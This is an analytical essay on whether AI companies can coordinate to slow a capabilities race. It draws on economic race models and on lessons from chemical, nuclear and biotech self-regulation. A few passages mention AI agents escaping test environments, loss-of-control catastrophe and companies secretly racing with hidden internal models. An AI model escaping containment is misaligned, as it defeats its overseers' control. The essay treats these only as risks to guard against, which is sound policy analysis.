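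Trade penalties have a precedent in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but countries may hesitate to use them. Barrett (*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, 2008) argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warned that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy.

An AI club would need to control something that outsiders want. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, and MIRI's draft treaty would deny them to countries that stay out. But a chip ban is a worse penalty than Nordhaus's tariff in one respect, because the members lose the sales. It also takes effect slowly if the outsider already has large data centres. And it would not affect an American company that refused to join a voluntary agreement among its American competitors, unless the government was willing to deny chips to a domestic company.

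A club can also attract members with benefits. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that would help AI companies share computing power and data. It would charge them less than such deals cost to arrange directly, spend the fees on alignment research and shut out companies that bypassed it. But sharing computing power speeds up AI development. Kapelko accepts this, and finds that the scheme works only if the research it pays for doesn't also make models much more capable. That condition is demanding, because alignment research often turns out to be useful for building better products.

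### Races with one winner

In the 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the earliest of the AI models discussed here, teams give up speed for safety. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which means no risk. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. If enmity is 1, its safety level is 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, its safety level is 0.5. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can develop AI with full safety and still win. Lower enmity allows more safety because the rival is less willing to risk disaster to overtake the leader.

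More competitors increase the risk of disaster. The average risk is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is enmity and *μ* is the highest capability a team can have, provided that *μ* is smaller than *e*. With *μ* at 0.5 and *e* at 1, the risk is about 83 per cent for two teams and 92 per cent for five. The risk rises because the winner tends to have a smaller lead when there are more teams, which leaves it less room to take safety precautions.

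An agreement to share the winnings would lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge by each company to donate part of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. If companies pledge half, and value those causes as highly as winning the profit themselves, enmity is effectively halved. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, that would be enough for full safety. The pledge would take effect only once every competitor had signed. This makes signing first much less risky, because no company would be the only one giving its profits away, but it also lets any one company block the scheme by refusing to sign.

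*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how careful and careless behaviour might spread as developers copy whoever does best. Careless developers work *s* times as fast as careful ones, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race, developers are better off as a group if all are careful whenever the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*. But careful behaviour prevails only when the chance is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, carelessness spreads even though everyone would do better if all were careful.

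Han and colleagues also included developers that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy does well in long races, where the gains along the way matter more than the final prize. It hardly helps in short races, because a careless developer can win before its rival's response does it much harm. If AI companies believe the decisive part of the race will be short, they are therefore less likely to respond to one company's caution by being careful themselves.

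Han and colleagues conclude that regulation could be harmful below the lower threshold, because speed is worth the risk there. But they count only the developers' gains and losses, and the risk may not be acceptable to everyone else who would live with the consequences.

### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

In the 2016 race model, each team chooses its level of safety once, but real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two profit-seeking companies that can do this would slow down without a government forcing them to.

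Each company chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Safety knowledge sets a safety threshold for capability, which rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. As the gap between capability and safety widens, the hazard stays the same or rises.

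In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's capability advances. They assume *α* is larger than *β*, so both companies profit when they advance together. The companies discount future profits at rate *r*. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, level with the safety threshold.

The effective hazard summarises the danger of a race in one number. It is the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable to the companies as it is under the actual hazard, which changes over time. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs.

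| Effective hazard | What the companies can be expected to do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Race. Lasting pacing is impossible |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either race or pace, depending on what each expects from the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing can last, and a race in which neither ever slows cannot |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a world where both companies race with one where both pace. Racing makes each company's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the hazard is smaller than that, even a company that could set the speed for both would choose racing.

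The upper cutoff applies to a company whose rival will race whatever happens. If the company slows down from 1 to *g*, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in growth and can't prevent the harm its rival's progress does to it. It slows down only if the hazard is larger than the full loss of growth. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*β*, so the more a company suffers from its rival's progress, the wider the range in which the outcome depends on expectations.

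### A slowdown in numbers

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. They set the effective hazard between these, at 0.9. The value of each outcome is a multiple of the company's initial profit per unit of time.

- If both companies start level and pace forever, each gets 1/(3 − ½), which is 0.4.
- If both race forever, each gets 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.3448. So they both prefer pacing.
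- If a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and races again once the rival has caught up, it gets 0.3396.

In the last case, the slowdown starts with the leader at the safety threshold and its rival 0.1 behind. The rival closes the gap in 0.2 units of time. The leader's profits stay flat during the slowdown because the growth from its own progress exactly offsets the harm from its rival's. The leader earns 0.1504 in this period, and the race that follows adds 0.1892 after discounting. The short period of safety isn't quite worth the lead it gives up.

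If the rival slowed down after catching up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.37 to the leader, which is more than racing would be worth. So the leader's decision depends less on whether its rival slows down immediately than on what the rival will do once it catches up.

If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a company does better by slowing down briefly than by racing, even if its rival never slows, so it doesn't need a promise from anyone. At a hazard of 1.1, racing is worth 0.3226 and the same slowdown is worth 0.3274. This only justifies a short slowdown, because once the rival has overtaken the company, the rival alone determines the danger and the company gains no more safety by holding back.

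Voluntary restraint looks more achievable in this model than in the climate models, largely because the companies respond differently to cheating. In the climate example, the remaining members keep up most of their effort after one leaves. Here each company goes back to racing if the other does, so neither can benefit for long from racing while the other holds back. Nordhaus argues that such threats can support cooperation among only a few countries, because carrying them out also hurts the countries that made them. There are few enough frontier developers for the threat to be plausible, though there are more than the two in this model.

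A third company that always raced could be a serious problem. In the model, danger depends only on the most capable developer, so pacing by the other two would keep them safe only until the third overtook them. Fudenberg and Koh did not model this case, though it is the usual situation in partial coordination, where at least one capable developer stays out.

Their pacing strategy is demanding for the leader, which has to let its rival catch up before both start pacing. Amodei and others who want to use a lead for safety usually hope to keep some of it. The strategy also fails if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because waiting for safety to catch up would take so long, with the danger continuing throughout, that both companies prefer to keep racing. In this model, at least, companies that delay slowing down until the danger is obvious may find that they no longer want to.

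Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier, because a company gives up less growth by staying level with the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also helps if the hazard grows during the race, because a patient company gives more weight to the greater danger later. But when the hazard rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, mutual racing always remains stable at some levels of danger, however fast safety advances.

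Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that companies would lose in a disaster. A company that also cared about everyone else's losses would be more willing to slow down. On the other hand, both companies in their model know how large the hazard is, while real companies disagree about it a great deal. If one company believes the hazard is above the upper cutoff and the other believes it is below the lower one, the second will race whatever the first does.

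### Why hidden models make pacing harder

A threat to race in response to cheating is useless if nobody notices the cheating. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed delay *L* between building a model and releasing it. They assume that a model earns money, causes danger and becomes visible to the rival only after its release.

A company that secretly stops pacing can race for the whole delay before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps even if the rival starts racing immediately. The longer the delay, the more a company gains by cheating.

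If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, and the other numbers are as before, the outcome depends on the delay. With a delay of 0.3 units of time, cheating is worth about 0.38, less than the 0.4 from pacing, so the companies keep pacing. With a delay of 1, cheating is worth 0.41 and the companies stop pacing. The break-even delay is about 0.6. When the hazard is low, no delay is short enough for pacing to work, but when it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

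Fudenberg and Koh point out that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release. This is a better argument for Amodei's solo commitment than the hope that rivals will admire it, because a company that lets rivals verify that it isn't secretly racing gives them less reason to race. But rivals have to learn what the evaluators see, so an evaluator that reports only to the company's own board doesn't reassure them.

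Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information can also increase the danger. In their model, teams that know exactly how close their competitors are may take fewer safety precautions in order to win. The teams choose only once, so they can't use the information to detect cheating and respond to it. Transparency therefore seems most useful once companies have some understanding that they will all hold back. Without that understanding, a leader who learns that a rival is close behind could speed up.

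### One company's restraint in a race of three

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the difference between restraint by one company and a rule for all. Gan follows three equal companies through a critical period that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and keeps that share throughout. It also spends 5 per cent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

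A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But faster development also makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe at any of the three companies wipes out what they all stand to gain.

In this model, when the companies race, each spends half its computing power on capability research, and they get through the critical period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would maximise their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. The companies themselves would therefore be much better off under the rule.

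Gan explains the gap by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. Under a common rule, the only drawback of delay is that profits arrive later, so a 0.25 per cent reduction in the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) is enough. A racing company requires about 8.3 per cent. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the rest falls on its two rivals, and this raises the requirement to 0.75 per cent. The remaining 7.5 percentage points come from the prize, since every month of delay improves its rivals' chances of winning it.

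The race is much faster and riskier with more companies. Two companies would use 11 per cent of their computing power for capability research and take almost 28 months to finish, with a 53 per cent risk. Four or five would use as much as they could, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 per cent risk.

Gan then makes one of the three companies hold back and works out how the others respond.

| Restrained company's research share | Each rival's share | Risk if only one company holds back | Risk if all three adopt the same share | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved by one company |
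|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The rivals slow down somewhat in every row, but even when one company almost stops its capability research, they cut their own share only from 50 to 35 per cent. Gan concludes that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, and that a voluntary pledge on speed does little unless it binds everyone.

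The first conclusion follows from his figures, but they can also support a more favourable view of acting alone. One company out of three achieves between 27 and 30 per cent of the benefit, which is not far below its share of the industry. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 57 per cent would be an enormous achievement for a single company. Most of that reduction comes directly from its own restraint, since the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent if its rivals had carried on at 50 per cent.

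A company has little incentive to hold back alone, however, because it would give up most of its chance of winning the prize. The gain also depends on the company accounting for a third of the danger. If it were the safest of the three, its restraint would help less.

The rivals' response is much less certain than it appears in the table. When one company falls back, each of the others becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a month's head start may now improve its chances by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. With three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what a company would keep without winning it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline assumes exactly three times, so a very small slowdown produces no response. The threshold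 rises to eight times with four companies and 15 times with five.

A rule that requires more safety work without limiting speed would also reduce the risk. If all three companies raised the share of their computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though they would respond by racing faster. That is slightly lower than the risk if one company almost stopped. A common rule that delayed AI by at most 12 months would reduce the risk to 47 per cent. Gan also applies his model to the White House accord, which places no limit on speed.

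### What Gan's numbers depend on

Gan took the 18 months, the three companies and the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are judgements about a possible future, and he describes the results as illustrative. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the importance of a head start high enough that they would choose to. The model therefore shows how strongly competition must push companies for them to race this hard, but it can't show that they would.

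His results change considerably with a lower risk. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing company would then delay for a month only if that reduced the danger by at least 1.7 per cent, about seven times the reduction required under a common rule. When the risk is 75 per cent, it requires 33 times the reduction required under a common rule. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, the companies would use more than half their computing power for capability research even without a prize for arriving early. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though these don't assume a race at full speed.

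The model also works only if the critical period is long enough. If the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of a head start makes companies choose the assumed level of research. If the value of a head start is held fixed and the period is shortened to a year or less, companies race as fast as they can.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that safety research makes steady progress while capabilities stand still. In Gan's model, half of normal safety progress doesn't need dedicated computing power. Without such progress, delay would only prolong the danger, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold also keeps rising during a pause. If Amodei was right that researchers could have learned little during the pause proposed in 2023, both models overstate the benefit of slowing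 down then.

The 69-month figure needs particular caution because it assumes that each company would spend just 0.06 per cent of its computing power on capability research, which is close to a complete halt. A company would finish within six years only because its total computing power keeps doubling every six months. No government or company has proposed such a limit as a form of pacing, and MIRI's proposed halt would restrict computing power as well.

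Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether a voluntary promise to slow down could hold. Much of the disagreement comes from how they model the companies' choices. Gan's companies fix their research share for the entire period, so they can't answer a broken promise by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can speed up in response, and that threat may lead both to keep the promise. Gan acknowledges that such responses could change his results. Real companies can change their plans, but building data centres and training models takes months, so they would respond more slowly than the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

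### How long a lead lasts

How much a leading developer can slow down before losing its lead depends on how fast its followers move. Suppose it is six months ahead, roughly what Scher and colleagues guessed for the American lead over the nearest Chinese company. If the leader pauses completely and the follower keeps going at full speed, the lead is gone in six months. If the leader instead continues at half speed, the lead lasts a year, and at nine-tenths of full speed it lasts five years. Slowing down can therefore go on much longer than a pause, but it gains no more safety time in total, because each month of delay uses up a month of the lead.

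In both models, a company that is behind can go as fast as the leader. Real followers may depend partly on the leader. They can read its published research and imitate its products, and Bessent claims that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. If half of a follower's progress came from the leader, a six-month lead would last a year if the leader paused completely. A follower that depended entirely on the leader would never catch up, because its progress would stop soon after the leader's did.

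The same dependence makes it harder to predict what an outsider would do during a long pause. It might have the money and staff to do more research of its own once it had less to copy. If so, its progress would slow at first and then recover, and the leader would have less time than an estimate based on the early months would indicate.

A leader could try to lengthen its lead by publishing less and making its models harder to copy. In Gan's model, this would give companies more reason to race, because they race partly to get ahead and stay there. If they all published every advance in capability at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan admits that real open releases fall well short of this, because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read the results too. A safety objection is that open weights help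 people who want to misuse a model.

A lead may also be too valuable to give up. In Gan's model, a company six months ahead of two equal rivals has about a 44 per cent chance of winning the prize, and 33 per cent if it lets them catch up. If the prize is control of the most valuable industry, that difference of 11 percentage points is worth a great deal of money. A six-week delay gives up far less, which may be one reason Anthropic was willing to announce one.

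How long a lead must be to matter may also depend on the danger. If other developers soon match the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI expects, holding back such a model would keep those abilities from attackers only briefly. But defenders could use even a few months to find and fix software flaws, whether or not any rival slowed down.

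## What industries achieved by regulating themselves

Economists can only model how AI companies might treat a safety agreement, but other fields have tried such agreements, some for decades. In each of the four cases here, members of a field agreed to restrain themselves because one careless member could discredit or endanger the rest. The cases differ in how many members took part and in what happened to those who broke the agreement.

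| Case | Who took part | Who stayed out | What held participants to their word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, from 1989 | 130 companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996 | More than a thousand companies, most of them smaller | Pressure from other executives, and outside certification from 2005 |
| The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, from 1979 | Every US utility that ran a nuclear plant | Nobody | Grades shown to rival chief executives, insurance rates, and a regulator that could close plants |
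| The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, from 2009 | Makers of custom DNA with, by their own account, about 80 per cent of world capacity | The remaining suppliers | Reputation, and little else |
| The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | The laboratories able to do the experiments | Nobody, as far as is known | Scientific reputation and the agencies that paid for research |

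### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The big companies concluded that they could do little about this on their own. In October 1989 their trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created an environmental code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The policy researcher Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

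Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. For instance, members had to keep reducing their waste, but they could do so by redesigning production or by using less office paper. Each year the chief executive signed the company's assessment of its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one by the time King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

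King and Lenox wanted to know whether embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good practice could improve companies' behaviour without penalties, or whether companies would join for the reputation and then do little. They used a federal register of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

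The companies that joined were larger and better known than those that didn't, and they polluted more than others in the same lines of business. A company with a bad record has a lot to gain from a good label. As a result, the public could tell very little from membership about how clean a company was.

Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this test relied on only the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Their study makes it hard to believe that the programme improved members' performance much, though it doesn't prove that the programme made them worse.

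One difficulty is that companies choose whether to join. If those that find pollution hardest to cut are the keenest to join, they will lag behind non-members even when the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using conditions at a company's other plants, which affect its decision to join but not the pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without directly changing that plant's emissions. The method assumes that Dow doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to the other, which is debatable.

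Across 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership offset between three and four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size in most tests and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in several, but it didn't show members doing better either.

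Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and that these inspections may have been more lenient. Inspectors seem to have treated membership as a sign of good conduct, but the emissions data did not support that assumption.

The evidence on accidents is much more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69 per cent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though even this would avoid about $180 million in losses a year.

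The difference is probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. Companies therefore had a selfish reason to use good advice about accidents. If AI companies are similar, voluntary schemes will probably do more to keep agents inside their test environments than to make companies give up profitable releases, because an escape embarrasses the developer.

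### When outside certification changed nothing

From 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Many critics had wanted this, and King and Lenox had hoped it would make the programme work. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

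The auditors certified that a company had a proper management system, not that its emissions were low. According to Quality Digest, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements also fell from 87 per cent in 1988 to only 25 per cent by 2002. An auditor who confirms that a company is doing what the law already demands won't change much. AI audits could fail in the same way if the auditor only checks that a developer has a safety framework and follows its own procedures.

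Toxicity-weighted emissions from the chemical industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the ten years that King and Lenox studied. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed critics' attention to non-members. If so, a partial scheme can improve outsiders' conduct more than members', which would be a point in favour of partial AI agreements. However, the law increasingly required what the programme's codes did during the same period, and the public register exposed members and non-members alike to scrutiny, so Responsible Care may deserve little of the credit.

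### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every utility with a nuclear plant joined. Claims Journal (2010) describes INPO as a little-known watchdog that relies on sharing safety know-how and on peer criticism.

They had a strong common interest. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told his counterparts that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain that electricity can come from other sources, so the public could do without nuclear plants and close them all after another accident at any one. The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of the institute,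 from McCarthy's remark. Rees considers the institute a surprising success for self-regulation.

INPO sends review teams to each plant, with some members on loan from other utilities. The teams examine the operators' knowledge, the condition of the equipment, the procedures and the quality of management. By August 2010 INPO had carried out more than 1,200 reviews, an average of over 16 per plant. It presents the results in person to the utility's chief executive, in front of the managers.

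Once a year, the utilities' chief executives all meet privately, and INPO's president shows them every utility's grade, from one for the best to five for the worst. One executive told Rees that those whose utilities got a one "puff up and get a big smile", while those whose utilities got a four or five sit through a frank discussion of their problems. He called it "management by embarrassment". According to Taylor and Wolak, it has been very effective at getting the owners of the worst plants to improve them.

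INPO at first sent its plant reports to the whole industry, to shame the poor performers. Chief executives worried about the risks of circulating such documents, so INPO's reviewers softened their language. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its reviewers became more candid. Rivals still learn one another's grades at the annual meeting, but not the details. AI companies could copy this arrangement, so that a rival could learn that a developer's containment was poor without learning how it trains its models.

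Embarrassment didn't always work. INPO found poor management at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, and serious problems again a year later. A stern letter from INPO's president and a private meeting with the company's leaders didn't fix them either. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then formed a panel of industry executives, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. The new managers carried out INPO's reforms.

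INPO cannot close a plant, but it can pass its assessment of one to the NRC, which can. King and Lenox report that INPO did this twice, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown after its own inspection. Utilities also competed far less than chemical companies do, because the government regulated their revenues, so a utility could help another run its reactor safely without losing customers to it.

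The industry's plants went from producing less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s to almost 91 per cent in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them before the accident. But Taylor and Wolak name several causes of these improvements besides INPO. The NRC changed its own oversight, state regulators began to reward reliable plants, and bigger companies took over many reactors from smaller ones. The number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by the time they wrote.

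Nobody can separate these causes as economists did for chemicals. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join a scheme at about the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore statistically weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not.

INPO is also poor evidence that partial agreements work. If a tenth of the utilities had refused to join, the members could have run perfect plants and still lost their industry to an accident at an outsider's plant. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which said that an industry's reputation "ultimately turn[s] on its lowest-performing members". INPO included the nuclear industry's lowest performers, and because reactors needed NRC licences, no utility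 could legally run one beyond the government's reach.

### Insurance as a means of enforcement

A utility's conduct can also affect what it pays for insurance. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO, listed insurance rates among the ways to hold its members accountable, alongside grades and pressure from the industry. American nuclear utilities insure their plants through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. They share the losses from one another's accidents, so they have a financial reason to want careless members to pay more.

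When INPO was new and had a budget of $11 million a year, Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* proposed that Congress abolish the NRC and the government's nuclear insurance programme, and leave safety to a standards body that answered to insurers. Thirty years later Bill Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, considered an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. It might give its evaluations to insurers and regulators, but he wanted the government "very strongly" behind it, Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported. Oil companies had given him reason to be wary. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that their trade association had spent years resisting mandatory safety management systems and defending voluntary ones.

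Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains how an insurer can counteract this by charging careless customers more, making them bear part of each loss, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. Safety improves only if these measures outweigh the loss of caution, and critics have documented insurers that charged too little to win customers or settled for superficial checks. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, although the company did not pay for the research.

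Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. A developer with $50 billion in assets has little financial reason to worry about the second half of a $100 billion disaster, because the first half would already have bankrupted it. He would have the law require a few leading developers to carry catastrophe insurance, ideally from a single mutual, and bar them from using an insurer owned by just one of them. He thinks such a mutual is unlikely to form unless policymakers intervene.

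A mutual would give AI companies some of the common interest that nuclear utilities had, since each would pay for the others' accidents. It would probably work better for escaped agents and cyberattacks than for the loss of control that MIRI fears, because no insurer could pay out after a disaster that killed its customers. It would also leave out any developer not covered by the law requiring it. Mengesha suggests using the same tools differently: companies would post bonds or insurance and forfeit them if they failed to act on warning signs as promised, even if no accident had happened.

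### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply someone who might be building a biological weapon. In 2009 several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and ask an expert to look at anything suspicious. The consortium says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

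Few AI agreements cover that much of an industry. But as with misuse of AI models, a customer refused by one supplier can try another, so market share is a poor measure of protection. A scheme with 80 per cent of the market could stop nearly all dangerous orders or very few, depending on how easily customers could find a supplier outside the scheme that was able to make the sequence.

Screening also costs members money. The software flags many harmless orders, and a trained biologist has to check them. The cost of these checks doesn't fall much as DNA gets cheaper, so it makes up a growing share of the price of an order. A supplier that skips screening can charge less and deliver faster, and honest customers have no particular reason to pay more for screening they don't need.

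In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disclosed that nearly all of several dozen suppliers, including consortium members, had filled test orders that careful screening should have stopped. Expert testers are harder to catch than most criminals, and screening may still deter people with less skill. But the result suggests that bringing the remaining suppliers into the consortium would not be enough, because the members' own screening had serious gaps.

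Governments can reward careful suppliers by sending them customers. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which researchers with federal money would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Screening, otherwise a burden on suppliers, would become a condition of selling to a large part of the American market. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the framework.

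### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists, several of them pioneers of the technique, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

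No law required the moratorium, but no laboratory is known to have broken it. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of the people most likely to win a race had signed the letter. They gave up only certain experiments, and only for about seven months. Scientists also had little to gain by cheating, because they earn credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed them. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a secret model by using it to speed up its own research.

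In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the precautions into guidelines for the institutions it funded. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. Even so, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved DNA. Unlike most of the scientists who had observed the moratorium, the team had a prospect of commercial reward.

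Private companies were free to ignore the guidelines, but they generally followed them. Congress was considering bills that would have made the rules compulsory for everyone, and companies preferred guidelines to a law. Some cities passed their own rules, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1977. Companies also hired their scientists from universities where the guidelines already applied, and a company that had ignored the accepted precautions would have had a weak defense in court after an accident. From 1980 the NIH let companies register their work voluntarily. By then it had begun to relax the guidelines, as experience made the original fears look exaggerated, so they became easier to follow.

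In this case a rule that applied only to some spread to the others. But the NIH paid for much of the field, companies depended on people it had trained, and Congress might have acted if the companies had refused to follow the rule. Governments do not pay for most frontier AI research, so they have much less of this kind of influence over AI companies.

A later attempt at restraint in biology failed. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create children with heritable gene edits until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, which Chinese guidelines also prohibited. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had spoken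 out publicly. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

Gene editing in 2018 was cheap and widespread, so the norm had to restrain thousands of laboratories instead of a handful. Fear of exposure also failed to deter He Jiankui, because he seems to have expected admiration. Nearly everyone else obeyed the norm, but that would be little help against a weakest-link risk.

### How AI companies compare

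In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes discipline their members with the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners, judge compliance impartially, and give members a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care's experience after 2005 suggests that impartial checks do little unless they measure results and members face real consequences for bad ones.

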